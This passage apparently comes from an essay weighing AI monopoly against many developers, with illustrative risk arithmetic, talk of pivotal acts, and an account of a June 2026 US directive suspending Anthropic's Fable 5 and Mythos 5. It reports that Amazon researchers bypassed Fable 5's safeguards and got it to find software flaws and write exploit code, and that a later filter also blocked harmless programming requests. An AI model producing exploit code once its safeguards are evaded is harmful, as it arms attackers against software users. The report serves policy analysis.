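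On the other hand, one system is easier to check than ten thousand. If every system has a 0.1% chance of being misaligned, ten thousand groups would build about ten misaligned systems, while a monopolist would have a 0.1% chance of building one. But the monopolist's chance is probably higher, because its system has to be powerful enough to stop everyone else, and a developer in a race has less time to test it. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about aligning such a system, which is one reason his argument for pivotal acts gives little support to anyone who wants to attempt one now.

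Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to establish a monopoly has a 20% chance of ending in disaster through misalignment, tyranny or war, and otherwise removes the danger for good. If a world with many owners has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it takes about 22 years to reach the same total risk. At 10% a year, it takes about two years. This comparison favors monopoly, because it assumes that a monopolist that behaves well at first will always do so. If good defenses keep the annual risk low, waiting could be safer for decades, especially if people use that time to find better options.

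### The US directive of June 2026

In June 2026, the American government briefly decided who in the world could use two of the most capable AI models. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it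 switched off both models for everyone.

American customers therefore lost access along with foreign ones. Partners who were using Mythos 5 for defense also lost access, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that government users in allied countries did too. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers, sued the government. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's complaint that it "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously." Anthropic's older models remained available.

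Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The reason for the order is still disputed. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos.

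On June 26, the government allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the order. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, more than 18 days after the letter. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and more staff for joint testing.

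The government's concerns affected GPT-5.6 as well as Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The directive is some evidence for Critch's view that governments can act when a developer's AI alarms them, since the government acted within three days of the release. But acting so quickly made the order less accurate. It was supposed to exclude foreigners but shut out everyone, including people repairing software. It also didn't remove the ability that had caused the alarm. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but in any case the order couldn't recall models that other developers had already released.

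It also gave other countries a reason to avoid depending on American AI. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems because the United States might deny them access to GPS. CEPA reports that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, and points to Chinese open-weight models as an alternative. Trying to control the technology can therefore encourage its spread. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can also use such restrictions as political leverage over companies.

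The directive worked at once because a single company ran both models and obeyed the law, which greatly limits its use as a model for a monopoly. If ten thousand groups each had their own general AI, many outside the United States and some hidden, the Commerce Department could not reach most of them with a directive.

It is also unclear whether the department had the authority to send this one. Mayer Brown explains that the department had long held that using software remotely isn't an export. It adds that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power yet. The courts haven't settled the question in Legion's case. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that the company withdrew its claims within days of the government's decision to lift the order.
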